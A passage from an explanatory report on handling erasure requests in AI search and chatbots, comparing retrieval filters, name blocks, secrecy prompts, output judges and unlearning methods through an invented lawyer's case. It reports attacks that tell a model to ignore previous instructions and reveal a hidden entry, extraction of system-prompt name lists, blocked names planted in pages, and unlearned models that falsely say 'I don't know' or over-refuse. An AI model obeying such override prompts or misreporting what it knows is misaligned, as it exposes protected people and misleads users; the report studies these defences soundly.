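The operator can fix the simplest version of this by applying removals to the whole task. Once a listed name has appeared in the user's request, an earlier query or a fetched page, the system drops the addresses listed for that name from all later search results. It must also check pages that the agent opens directly, since the agent can reach the round-up by following links. Few pages are removed unnecessarily, because even a name that turns up by accident removes only the few addresses listed for it. The fix doesn't help with pages that nobody has listed.

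### Namesakes and variant spellings

An operator might be tempted to deal with unlisted pages by blocking every page that contains the name. An invented count shows what this would do. Suppose the index holds 110 pages about Haldersee or people he could be confused with:

- Forty are about the lawyer. Thirty of these print his full name, six use a variant such as "C. Haldersee" or "Korvin Haldersee", and four only describe him.
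- Sixty print the same full name but are about the tenor or a dentist.
- Ten are about Carla Haldersee, whom newspapers also call "C. Haldersee".

Eight of the lawyer's pages mention the conviction. Five of them give his full name, two use a variant and one only describes him. Haldersee found the five with his full name and listed them in his request. The third rule in the table checks for a second detail as well as the name. We assume this detail appears on 33 of the lawyer's pages, including the seven that mention the conviction and name him in some form, and on five pages about other people.

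| Rule | Pages blocked | Wrongly blocked | Conviction pages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 90 | 85 | 3 |
| Full name or variant | 106 | 99 | 1 |
| Name or variant, plus "lawyer" or "Lünsand" | 38 | 31 | 1 |
| Addresses listed in the request | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Allowing for variant spellings catches two more pages about the conviction but blocks fourteen more harmless ones. The second detail helps much more. Of the 38 pages it still blocks wrongly, all but five are about the lawyer himself, such as his firm's website, and blocking them would be correct if he had asked for everything about him to be removed. None of the rules finds the page that describes him without naming him. Given these numbers, an operator would do best to use the third rule to find candidates, have a reviewer check them, and add the confirmed addresses to the list.

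Namesakes cause more trouble for a chatbot than for a search engine, because a reader who sees two links can usually tell they concern two people. Binns and Edwards mention an American lawsuit over an AI system that attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist, Jeffrey Battle, to a technology expert of the same name. Removals can make such mix-ups more likely. If a lawyer and a tenor share a name, and the filter drops most pages about the lawyer but leaves those about the tenor, the model may merge what remains and tell the lawyer's client that the lawyer sings in an opera chorus.

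### Adding a secrecy note

Researchers have tested two ways of suppressing material in retrieval without removing any documents. In *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added entries to the knowledge base, the collection of documents that the system searches. Each entry contains a long description of the topic to be suppressed, so that a search on the topic will find it, and an instruction to keep the topic confidential. When a user asks about the topic, the system retrieves the entry, and the model follows the instruction and declines to answer.

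The test covered 100 topics from Wikipedia, including works of fiction, technologies and celebrities, with five questions about each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed that the model had "forgotten" the topic. The method succeeded on 99.2% of questions with GPT-4o as the answering model, 99.5% with Gemini and 99.8% with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model. Preparing entries for five topics took about a minute, compared with 79 minutes for one of the methods that change the model's weights.

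These results depended on unusually good search, because GPT-4o itself picked out the entries and found the right one every time. With two more conventional retrieval methods, Self-RAG and Contriever, accuracy fell to 98.2% and 97.6%. The failures came from questions that didn't contain the topic's own words, the same problem that arises when a question doesn't name the person. In a case study on RAG-Flow, a ready-made RAG system for individuals and businesses, the search found the right entry for 96.2% of questions, and the method succeeded on 95.3%. With agents, it succeeded on 93.6%.

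Even with a retrieval rate of 96.2%, the risk of missing the entry at least once grows as an agent runs more searches. If each search independently had a 3.8% chance of missing the entry, the chance of at least one miss would be 32% over ten searches and 54% over twenty. Misses aren't independent, because they cluster in queries without the name, but an agent tends to produce such queries after its first search.

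The design has a more basic flaw for erasure because it stores the information it is meant to suppress. Wang and colleagues give an example entry containing the street address and email address of a made-up Emily Johnson, followed by an instruction to keep them secret. An operator who did this for Haldersee would answer an erasure request by writing a new document about his conviction. A table of names and web addresses is also a record about him, but it contains much less.

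The instruction can also fail. Wang and colleagues had attackers tell Llama-2-7b-chat to ignore its previous instructions and output everything it knew. The method blocked 81% to 84% of attempts when the attackers had seen none of the secret entry, but only about 21% when they had seen all of it. Users can't extract a passage this way if the filter has removed it, because the model never received it.

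Wang and colleagues object that it is difficult to find and delete every relevant document in a large collection that keeps changing. This is a fair point, since one entry can cover documents that nobody has found yet, including new ones. The method is therefore worth considering as a backstop for topics such as dangerous instructions, where the operator may keep the material as long as users don't see it. An erasure request also concerns whether the operator keeps the material.

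### Steering the query away

*C²U in RAG* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes the query rather than the documents. Embedding search represents the query and each document as an arrow of length one, and ranks the documents by how closely their arrows match the query's in direction. The method computes a direction representing an unwanted concept from 20 example documents. It then turns the query's arrow away from that direction, by a larger angle when the query is closer to the concept, up to a limit of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

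The researchers tested this on five collections of text with four embedding models. Each test index held 100 documents with the unwanted concept and 300 without. The concepts were things like a scientific topic or a film genre, not people. Before the change, 94.7% of the queries aimed at the concept returned at least one unwanted document in the top five results. Afterwards, 90.5% did. TOFU, the collection closest to this report's subject, consists of questions and answers about invented authors, and its unwanted concept was a sensitive topic in their biographies. The figure for TOFU fell from 84.4% to 81.2%.

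The measure is harsh because a query counts as clean only if all five results are clean, and a quarter of the documents in each index were unwanted. The share of unwanted documents among the top five fell further, by about 13 percentage points on average across ordinary and deliberately altered queries. That reduction might be worthwhile for a film genre, but it does little for Haldersee because the model can report his conviction from a single page.

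The researchers also combined four concepts, all research fields on arXiv, a site for scientific papers. Each concept had its own direction, but all four shared one limit on how far the query could turn. They compared this with turning the query away from the average of the four directions. Measured on the concept each method suppressed least, the separate directions did better by 4.1 percentage points. Number theory gained 14.2 points and artificial intelligence only 1.4. A reference filter given the correct concept labels for the documents scored about 72 points in the same test. An earlier two-concept version hadn't passed the researchers' own selection stage. Four broad topics already have to share one small turn, so thousands of names would leave almost nothing for each.

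In one comparison, an older technique called INLP, applied to Amazon reviews, reduced the share of unwanted documents by 15.8 points for queries meant to find them, but raised the share of unrelated queries that brought up an unwanted document by 17.6 points. An operator could easily overlook this side effect. If it occurred with a page about Haldersee's conviction, fewer people who asked about him would see the page, but more people who asked about something else would. Duan and colleagues' own method didn't have this side effect on average in any of the five collections. They tested only retrieval, not answer generation, and write that the method is no substitute for privacy deletion.

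### What AI search companies promise

The companies that run AI search have published very little about delisted pages. Google's description of its delisting process covers Google Search, Image Search, Video Search and Google News. It doesn't mention AI Mode, the Gemini chatbot or AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. One could still read it as including AI Overviews, since they are part of Google Search.

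Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (2024) reported that AI Overviews seemed slower than web search to drop pages that Google or the site's owner had removed from the index. Those pages were removed for reasons other than privacy, and Google may have changed the system since. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2025) describes how site owners can use preview controls to keep a page's content out of Google's AI features. Haldersee would have to persuade the newspaper to use them.

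Microsoft says its removals filter Bing results for queries that include the person's name, and doesn't mention Copilot, its AI assistant. DuckDuckGo gets many of its results from Bing and tells people to send removal requests to Bing. A service built on another company's index can thus inherit that company's delistings, as long as it doesn't remove the name from the user's query before passing it on.

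OpenAI has its own removal procedure. According to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a successful request prevents the personal data from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. Unlike delisting, this isn't limited to queries that contain the person's name. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may get personal information from a web search as well as from training. The person must supply links to the relevant chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity, and OpenAI recommends including any web addresses that those chats cite. OpenAI also considers whether the information helps users to assess professional services, which might count against a lawyer's request. It doesn't explain how it carries out a removal, or whether ChatGPT's search respects delistings by Google or Bing, but it tells people to contact search engines separately.

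Perplexity, whose product answers questions using web searches, is even vaguer. Gomez, in *How long does Perplexity retain my search history*, writes that the company balances a person's privacy against the public's interest in the information, and that it may decline to remove material about criminal convictions or professional malpractice, for example. She doesn't mention pages that search engines have delisted.

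Haldersee should therefore assume that his successful request to one search engine binds nobody else. He would have to write to each company and then ask each chatbot the client's two questions himself, along with the one that leaves out his name.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose every filter works, and the client asks, "Was Corvin Haldersee convicted in 2009?" The system has removed the round-up and the blog post, so nothing it fetches bears on the question. Wang and colleagues' set-up instructs the model to answer the question directly when the search returns no entry, so it answers from its weights. If the newspaper's archive was in the training data and the model memorised the report, the client still learns about the conviction, and the answer no longer cites a page that Haldersee could ask someone to remove.

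One of Wang and colleagues' experiments allows an estimate of how often this happens, although none of these researchers set out to measure it. They tested entries that contained the secrecy instruction but not the description that makes an entry easy to find. For the Wikipedia topics, the system fetched the entry for 25.2% of questions and the method succeeded on 28.3%. If the instruction worked every time the model received it, the model withheld the information for only about 4% of the questions where the entry was not fetched. The same calculation also gives about 4% for texts that the researchers had trained the model on themselves. In both tests, the model had been chosen or trained so that it could answer the questions. A model is much less likely to have memorised one newspaper report about a local lawyer, and the danger then is that it makes up an answer.

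The operator can instead tell the model to answer only from the fetched pages and to report when they don't contain the answer. This is worth doing, but the instruction can fail, as the secrecy note can. A partly empty result is harder to handle than an empty one. The client's search still returns Haldersee's website, his interview and his court cases, so the system registers a successful search, and the model may fill the one gap from its training while citing the other pages. The instruction also has to be the same whether the filter removed the pages or none existed, because a model told about removed pages may tell the user.

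A stricter option is to show no generated answer at all. In its February 2025 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, Microsoft (2025) explains that Bing's safety classifiers can withhold a generated answer or send the user from AI search to ordinary web search. Microsoft doesn't say that it does this for delisted names. If it did, the client would see only the usual list of links, with no information from the model's weights. Searches for the tenor, the dentist and everyone else called Corvin Haldersee would also return no generated answer.

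## Blocking a name in prompts and answers

Filtering the retrieved pages can't stop a model from stating Haldersee's conviction from its weights. But the client's question and the model's answer both pass through the operator's software, so the operator can check each for his name without changing the model. The operator can also put his name in the system prompt, the instructions it places ahead of every conversation.

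### Matching the name

The crudest filter searches the text for names on a list and stops the conversation if it finds one. Looking up a name takes far less computing than generating a single word, even with a million names on the list. The operator can add or delete a name in minutes.

The operator has to check answers as well as questions because, as Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, a model can output memorised personal data when nobody has asked about the person. Chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, and the filter can't recognise "Corvin Haldersee" until the surname is complete. By then the client may have read half a sentence about a drink-driving lawyer. The operator can either hold back the last few words at all times or wipe the answer from the screen when the filter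 finds the name.

A filter on answers can't catch a reply that doesn't contain the name. If the client asks, "Was Corvin Haldersee ever convicted? Answer yes or no," the reply is a single word. A filter on questions would catch that one, but neither filter would catch a yes or no to "Was the tenancy lawyer on Harbour Street ever convicted?"

If a tenor and a dentist share the name of the man who requested erasure, a name block also hides everything the chatbot could tell anyone about them, whereas delisting would hide only one page.

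### The "David Mayer" block

OpenAI has used filters of this kind. On the last weekend of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended with an error message if the name appeared anywhere in a prompt. One user typed "reyam divad" and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left, but this request also failed. That prompt didn't contain the name, so the filter must also have checked the answers. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT started to answer "Who is David Mayer?", stopped partway and deleted what it had written.

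OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". By Tuesday ChatGPT could write the name again, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT now replied that the name could refer to several people.

Five other names stayed blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* looked for the reasons:

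- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false statements about him. A reader noticed the block about a month later.
- Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him.
- Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had posted about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted.
- Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, had not asked for anything.
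- Nobody could explain David Faber, a television news anchor.

Only the block on Scorza's name has a visible link to an erasure request, and Techdirt only inferred that link. A notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain directs, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT broke down whenever his name was the answer to a question.

OpenAI never revealed which David Mayer its tool had flagged. Some users suspected it was an heir to the Rothschild banking family. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* describes another candidate, a theatre professor in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias, and the mix-up disrupted the professor's travel and bank transfers until he died in 2023.

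The block affected every David Mayer, whichever one had prompted it. If a David Mayer had pasted a covering letter into ChatGPT for correction, his signature would have ended the conversation. Entrepreneur also reported a theory from Ars Technica that attackers could use blocked names to interfere with the chatbot, for example by hiding one in a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

The error message also drew attention to the people it was supposed to protect. Haldersee's prospective client would have learned nothing about 2009 from it, but would have had good reason to wonder what he was hiding. Turley told 404 Media that ChatGPT "never reached out" to him, and he complained to reporters that the program had falsely accused him and then "effectively erased" him.

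### Recognising a question about a person

A model can judge whether a text concerns someone even if it doesn't contain the name. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. They took a model trained on TOFU's 4,000 questions about invented authors and tried to suppress information about two, ten or twenty of those authors by filtering its answers. One filter matched names. For two others, they gave a model the names and asked whether the answer contained information about any of those people. The fourth was a small classifier trained on top of Llama-2-7b.

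| Filter | Two authors: questions blocked | Two authors: other questions answered | Twenty authors: questions blocked | Twenty authors: other questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4 with the list | 95% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7b with the list | 82.5% | 75.3% | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| Trained classifier | 97% | 99% | 97% | 93% |

Name matching did so well because nearly every TOFU question contains the name of exactly one author. Thaker and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the benchmark and don't expect the method to work in general. When given a longer list of names, Llama-2-7b blocked most questions about people who weren't on it. That model is now very old, but the result is a reason not to give this job to the cheapest model available.

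Even the classifier's 99% would be poor in a public chatbot, where very few questions concern anyone on the list. If one question in 10,000 does, then out of a million questions the classifier would correctly block 97 and wrongly block about 10,000. An operator can avoid most of these errors by looking up the name first and using the classifier only to decide which Corvin Haldersee the user means. Questions about the tenor would then be answered, but so would the question about the lawyer on Harbour Street, because it doesn't contain the name.

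### Telling the model to keep quiet

Binns and Edwards describe a system prompt that lists everyone who has made an erasure request and instructs the model not to mention them. The method needs no extra software, and a capable model can follow the instruction when a person is identified by a nickname or a description.

Instructing a model to withhold information has worked much better for some models and topics than for others. Thaker and colleagues told several models to answer as if they had never known about the Harry Potter books. The instruction halved Llama-2-7b's score for familiarity with the books, and larger models followed it better. But a similar one-line instruction about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark didn't change the model's answers. The Harry Potter instruction also lowered Llama-2-7b's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 58% to 19%.

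If a chatbot company received one erasure request for every hundred of Google's 1.7 million, and listed the names in the model's instructions at five tokens each, the model would have to process more than 86,000 tokens of names with every conversation. A user who got the model to repeat its instructions would also obtain the list of people who wanted to be forgotten. A separate filter avoids both problems because the model never receives the filter's list.

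### Checking and rewriting the answer

Researchers have since built filters that revise an answer. In *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues at Google (2026) had one model draft an answer and a second model judge whether it revealed anything about the erased person. If the draft failed, the first model received the judge's reasons and tried again.

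The evaluation tested ten pairings of models on questions about well-known people, and a separate model scored the results from 0 to 10. The average score rose from 6.1 to 9.0 after an average of 2.7 rounds. The starting average of 6.1 is for models given only an instruction to withhold the information, and the worst of them scored 2.8.

The researchers used a sample of questions to set the maximum number of rounds so that at least 90% of answers should pass. This guarantee holds on average over similar questions, and passing means only that the judge approved the answer. If the judge is wrong about 5% of answers, the guarantee drops to 85%. When no draft passes, the procedure returns the best one, although an operator could withhold the answer instead. Each extra round requires generating and judging another full answer, and the user can't read anything until the judging is finished.

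Longer lists may be manageable. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes ALU, a system in which one model call writes the answer, others produce and score redacted versions, and a last one combines the best of them. According to the survey, ALU handles thousands of targets without losing performance, but it needs more computing than methods that change the model's weights once.

A model's answers can also show that it has a filter. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared filtered models with a model never trained on two of the TOFU authors. When asked about those authors, the untrained model produced plausible biographies whose wording overlapped with the correct answers by about 41%. With an output filter, the overlap was zero, so nothing leaked, but the filtered model scored 0.0002 on a statistical test where the untrained model scores 1.

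Their own method, GUARD, scored 0.16, with an overlap of 39%. A classifier first decides whether a question concerns an erased author. The system then finds the most similar question in the forget set, takes the key phrases from its stored answer, and blocks the model from generating them or words with similar meanings. Answers to other questions stayed as good as before. But the operator would have to keep a file linking Haldersee to a drink-driving fine in order to know which words to block, so GUARD shares the basic flaw of the secrecy note in retrieval.

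Other researchers use small helper models to make unwanted words less likely while the main model writes. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested this on 40 TOFU questions by giving the model two correct answers about an author before asking for a third fact, and the suppression still worked. When the attacker built up to the question over a conversation, a single exchange completely reversed the effect of SimNPO, a method that changes the model's weights. In *Divergence Decoding* (2026), the helper approach also worked when the researchers asked for the same information repeatedly.

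These tests are small and concern invented authors, but they are evidence against the assumption that a change to the weights is always harder to get around than a measure outside the weights.

### Whether hiding an answer counts as erasure

Companies' terms have been vague about what a person can expect. Binns and Edwards report that very few large providers mentioned data protection in their terms in March 2023. A year later most did, but they still gave little detail about remedies. OpenAI's current promise to keep the person's data out of ChatGPT's responses goes further, but OpenAI could fulfil it with just a filter.

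In 2023, the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff discovered that ChatGPT was giving users the false information that he was dead. He asked OpenAI to erase his data and, by his account, the company put a filter on his name. Hanff replied that this wasn't erasure and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and all training data containing his personal data. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done so. The demand was extreme but had some precedent, as the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models in several consumer protection cases.

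In another complaint, noyb asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth. A name block can hide the date only by hiding everything about the person, and it can't correct the date.

The wording of Article 17 supports Hanff, since it requires erasure and contains no exception for cost. If the weights hold his data, a company that only filters its answers still stores that data, and storage is a form of processing under the GDPR.

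Thaker and colleagues argue that a filter can protect someone as well as a change to the weights when people can use the model only through the company's own service. Neither helps if the company has already published the weights, because it can't recall the old copies. They add that researchers haven't conclusively shown that either method meets the legal requirements. The Hamburg authority's view is that the weights contain nothing to erase, in which case a reliable filter would fully satisfy the request.

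Search engines also hide results without deleting them, but they keep the page so that other searches can find it. If a chatbot never reveals the conviction in any answer, the company has no such reason to keep it in the weights and can argue only that removing it would cost too much.

Binns and Edwards propose a proportionality test for when a company can't fully satisfy every request without severely damaging the model. The company would sort requests by how badly the output violates the person's rights and how much harm it does. Courts have long weighed intrusions on civil liberties this way, and Binns and Edwards would use human rights case law to set firm limits. They would also consider the environmental impact of retraining and the public benefits of the models. They cite Anna Popowicz-Pazdej's suggestion that approximate unlearning may be enough where complete, verifiable deletion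 is impossible.

Under such a test, Varnholt would have a strong claim to more than a filter over the invented fraud fine, but almost none over her clinic's address. Haldersee's conviction is true, old and minor, and could be decided either way. The proposal sets no thresholds, and the company would be the first to estimate the harm to the person and its own costs. It would benefit from a high cost estimate, so a regulator would have to demand evidence. The EDPB's 2024 opinion doesn't settle whether a filter is enough, so it doesn't rule out this approach.

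The cost also depends on when the company acts. Thaker and colleagues suggest using instructions to hide data until engineers can fine-tune the model. Binns and Edwards suggest checking the training text against the list of erasure requests before training, with filters as a backup. A company that cannot afford to retrain its model for Haldersee today can still leave the newspaper's report out of the next model's training data, and cost would be a weak reason for including it again.

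## Choosing what the trained model should say about an erased person

A filter doesn't change the model's weights. To change them, engineers have to train the model further, and before they start, someone has to decide how the trained model should answer questions about the erased person. Suppose a prospective client asks a chatbot without web access, "Was Corvin Haldersee, the tenancy lawyer in Lünsand, convicted in 2009?" The model could decline to discuss Haldersee, reply "I don't know", or answer as it would have if the newspaper report had never been in its training text. The choice determines what a stranger can infer from the answer and affects how much the training damages answers about other people.

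### Refusing by name

With a refusal target, engineers train the model to give a reply such as "Sorry, I'm unable to discuss Corvin Haldersee." The reply contains nothing false, and engineers can check for it with a simple text search. It also repeats the name, so training ties the refusal to that name, which helps preserve the model's answers about other people.

However, an unusual refusal draws attention to Haldersee, as ChatGPT's error messages did to the people whose names it blocked. A partial refusal is worse, because if the model describes Haldersee's practice but refuses the question about 2009, the client can more or less infer the answer.

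*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant trained to conceal that a certain patient receives HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses a question about this in an unusual way, the refusal reveals the link between the patient and the treatment. In the paper's experiments, an outsider who could only send questions and read the replies identified the erased names with 100% accuracy.

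A model trained to refuse by name will also refuse questions about the tenor and the dentist who share Haldersee's name, so this approach has the same fault as a name block.

### Saying "I don't know"

"I don't know" is less conspicuous than a refusal, since a model ought to say it about most people. But it still stands out unless the model uses the same words for everyone else it has no information about. If the model normally says it can't find a person of that name and suggests checking the spelling, a bare "I don't know" about Haldersee is noticeable. The outsider in Au and colleagues' experiments looked for denials of knowledge as well as open refusals.

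The reply "I don't know" may also be untrue. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested this with questions about hazardous biology rather than people. A model trained to say "I don't know" did so fairly often, but still chose many correct options in multiple-choice questions on the same material. In another experiment, they scrambled the model's internal representation of the material before training it to say "I don't know". It declined 63% of the questions the first time they were asked, but only 26% both times when they were asked twice. Someone who repeated the question would therefore often have got an answer, though not necessarily a correct one.

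### Answering like a retrained model

According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the traditional goal is a model that behaves indistinguishably from one retrained without the data. This is appealing because a model that never processed the newspaper report can't leak it, and nobody can tell from its answers that Haldersee requested erasure.

In practice nobody has the retrained model to compare with. As Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, the company would first have to find every relevant passage in an enormous body of text. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as a model trained on all but a few of TOFU's invented authors.

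Yuan and colleagues asked such a stand-in about the authors it had never been trained on, and GPT-4o classified 74% of the answers as hallucinations. One answer described an author's father as a makeup artist and the mother as a research scientist, but the answer key lists the father as a civil engineer and the mother as unemployed. In a similar example from *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a retrained model confidently gave the wrong date for a contract between two made-up companies.

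The 74% probably overstates the problem for a current chatbot. The stand-in had just been trained on 3,600 questions about invented authors, all with definite answers, which would have taught it to give a definite answer about any author. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact rate. Haldersee asked the company to remove a true and minor conviction. If the model now returns the false claim that he was convicted of embezzlement, he is worse off, even if the model perfectly imitates a retrained one. Yuan and colleagues add that people may have to publish the true facts to correct the false ones. The output filter GUARD was scored on how well it imitated this kind of stand-in, so plausible false biographies counted in its favour.

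### Treating the person as unknown

The absence target therefore has to mean how a well-behaved model responds to an unknown name, rather than whatever a retrained model happens to output.

Engineers can observe this without retraining the model. They make up a name, say Torvald Essenbeck, ask whether the tenancy lawyer Torvald Essenbeck was convicted in 2009, and collect a few hundred answers. The training has worked if the answers about Haldersee vary in the same way as those about Essenbeck, suggest the bar association's directory as often, and contain no more invented facts. If the model makes up convictions for Essenbeck, the engineers have to fix that first.

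Many requests cover only some of the information about a person. Haldersee is happy for the chatbot to describe his practice, so he should be compared with another real lawyer for whom the model has professional information but no report of a conviction. For both lawyers, the model should say that it has no information about convictions. "No, he has never been convicted" would be false, and careless training examples could easily teach the model to say it.

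Training the model to answer as if it had never seen any text about the erased person is better for people who share that person's name than training it to refuse. If the erased person is a lawyer who shares a name with a tenor, the model could still describe the tenor, as long as it made clear that it was describing a singer.

Under the absence target, the client reads that the model has no information but not that the company deliberately removed it, which could be called deceptive. Gu and colleagues call unlearning honest if the model has really lost the material, says so when asked, and gives the same answer when asked again. By this test, "I have no information" is true if the removal worked and false if the conviction is still in the weights and the model has only been trained to say the phrase. A refusal by name is honest in both cases, which is the best argument for it. But a company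 can tell all its users that it removes personal information on request, as Microsoft does on Bing, without identifying anyone. The absence target therefore seems the better choice, provided that the training really removes the information.

### Tying a refusal to a name

In supervised training, engineers write the answers they want and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this to train a model to refuse questions about erased people, and called their method the Name-Aware Unlearning Framework.

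The researchers first built RETURN, a dataset of 2,492 real people with Wikipedia pages, and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. The open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered at least 80% of the questions correctly for 466 of these people. The researchers put a tenth of the 466 in the forget set and the rest in the retain set. They used half of each person's questions for training and half for testing, so the model had to refuse questions it had never been trained on.

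GPT-4 also wrote 100 refusal templates with a gap for the name. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse questions about everyone, so the researchers added examples about people in the retain set. They used these either to train the model on the correct answers or to keep its word probabilities close to the original model's.

They also made contrasting examples by moving questions from one person to another. A question about Robert Burns's nationality became one about Darrell Hammond, who was in the forget set, with a refusal as the answer. For Brian Eno, who was in the retain set, they reused a question about a film award, with the original model's reply as the answer. Names from both sets now appeared with the same kinds of question, so the model could tell whether to refuse only from the name.

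The table compares this with training the model to say "I don't know".

| Trained answer | Safeguard for other people | Correct answers lost about erased people | Correct answers kept about other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Correct answers | 89.7% | 60.6% |
| Refusal by name | Correct answers | 81.1% | 76.3% |
| "I don't know" | Original probabilities | 96.2% | 52.0% |
| Refusal by name | Original probabilities | 93.7% | 67.8% |

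Putting the person's name in the refusal made the model forget slightly less but preserved many more of its answers about other people. With the safeguard based on the original probabilities, most of the benefit came from the name rather than the borrowed questions. The average of the two scores was 74.1 for "I don't know", 79.1 for refusals by name without the borrowed questions, and 80.8 with them.

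Even so, the model lost between a quarter and a third of its correct answers about people it was not meant to forget. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues reduced the forget set to 1% of the 466 people, or about five, the model lost 72% of those answers. They had tied the number of retained examples to the size of the forget set, so the smaller set came with very few. An operator could use more, but a company that processes a few requests at a time would have to be careful to include enough.

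### Keeping "I don't know" from spreading

Yuan and colleagues explain why a model trained to say "I don't know" about an erased person so easily starts saying it about other people. The training raises the probability of "I don't know" for similar questions about anyone, until that reply becomes more likely than the correct answer. The usual safeguard, which keeps the correct answers about retained people probable, does little to prevent this because the training hardly lowers those probabilities.

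Their remedy, which they call answer preservation, compares the two replies directly. For each question about a retained person, it computes the ratio

p("I don't know" | question) / p(correct answer | question)

and trains the model to reduce it. The correction is weak while the correct answer is far ahead and gets stronger as "I don't know" catches up.

They tested this on 20 people from RETURN and measured how useful the model remained on questions about 20 others. Their combined score is zero if any of its components is zero. The original model scored 0.61, ordinary "I don't know" training reduced that to 0.00, and answer preservation kept it at 0.53. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, still fell from 51% to 34%.

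Gu and colleagues later found that models trained with this method still chose correct options after saying "I don't know". The method had largely stopped models from giving that reply about other people, but in their test it left much of the material it was meant to erase.

### Swapping in other people's names

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, came much closer to the absence target without writing any replies for the model to learn. Their dataset, Wikipedia Person Unlearning (WPU), covers 100 people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. They left out celebrities because facts about them appear in so many documents that removing those facts would damage the model. Haldersee is more obscure than the people in WPU, because the model, Llama2-7b-chat, had to answer at least four questions correctly about each person in the dataset.

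One of the 100 is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The sentence "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" should continue with "Rantzau". The facts of Wattenbach's life are the reason the opening words include 1819 and the reason the sentence continues with Rantzau. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. The opening words also influence the continuation directly, since "in the town of" is followed by a town's name whoever the sentence is about. The researchers wanted to keep this direct influence and remove the one that comes from the facts of Wattenbach's life.

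The standard correction is to hold the opening text x fixed and average over all the lives he might have had:

p(next word | do(x)) = Σₑ p(next word | x, e) · p(e)

Here e is one possible set of facts about him, and "do" means that the researcher sets the text, so that it no longer carries evidence about his life. The model has only one set of facts about Wattenbach, so the researchers approximated the others by changing his name:

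1. They replaced "Wilhelm Wattenbach" with another name, such as "Paul Marston", and instructed the original model to complete a passage about Marston.
2. They recorded the probability of every possible next word.
3. Where the model was likely to write Marston's name, they transferred that probability to Wattenbach's.
4. They repeated this with 20 names and averaged the results.

They then trained a copy of the model to reproduce these averages at every position in Wattenbach's Wikipedia page. They left the text about Rantzau and other places unchanged, so the training was unlikely to remove that information from the model.

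*Who's Harry Potter*, a 2023 method by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, used a single replacement and no third step. Its model sometimes switched to a different person in the middle of an answer. Averaging also made the model invent fewer facts. If each of the 20 names makes a different town 50% likely, the average gives each town only 2.5%, so no false birthplace stands out. As the researchers added names, replies like "I don't know" began to appear, although the training text contained no such replies.

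One study used five criteria to judge the result. The model should output nothing correct about the person, even under attack. It should answer other questions as before, including questions about other subjects on the same page. Its replies should make sense, and it should say that it doesn't know instead of making something up. Together, these criteria nearly define the absence target.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that their model responded to over 90% of questions about the erased people by stating that the information was unavailable, although one of their tables gives 84%, compared with 49% for their reconstruction of the 2023 method. They also asked about Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet. The version with 20 names replied that it was sorry but couldn't find anyone by that name, which might be misspelled. A version with one name described him as a Swiss-Italian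 physician.

On TOFU, however, the version with one name came closer to the retrained stand-in. The stand-in tended to strongly prefer some answers over others, and averaging had evened out these preferences. The researchers therefore had to choose between imitating a retrained model and avoiding invented facts, as one would expect from Yuan and colleagues' argument.

In a variant, they trained on fictitious biographies written by GPT-4 instead of the real Wikipedia pages, and the model forgot almost as much. This is attractive for erasure requests because a company could train its model to forget Haldersee's conviction without keeping a copy of the report.

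### Removing knowledge or obscuring it

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that swapping names doesn't remove any information from the model. They picture a model's knowledge as a network in which a link marked "born in" connects Wattenbach to Rantzau. Training on other people's lives adds links to Berlin or Geneva but leaves the link to Rantzau in place, so a well-chosen question can still retrieve his birthplace. They call this obfuscation. Real removal would make the model as uncertain about his birthplace as a model never trained on the fact. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model gives one answer all the probability and highest when it gives every answer the same probability.

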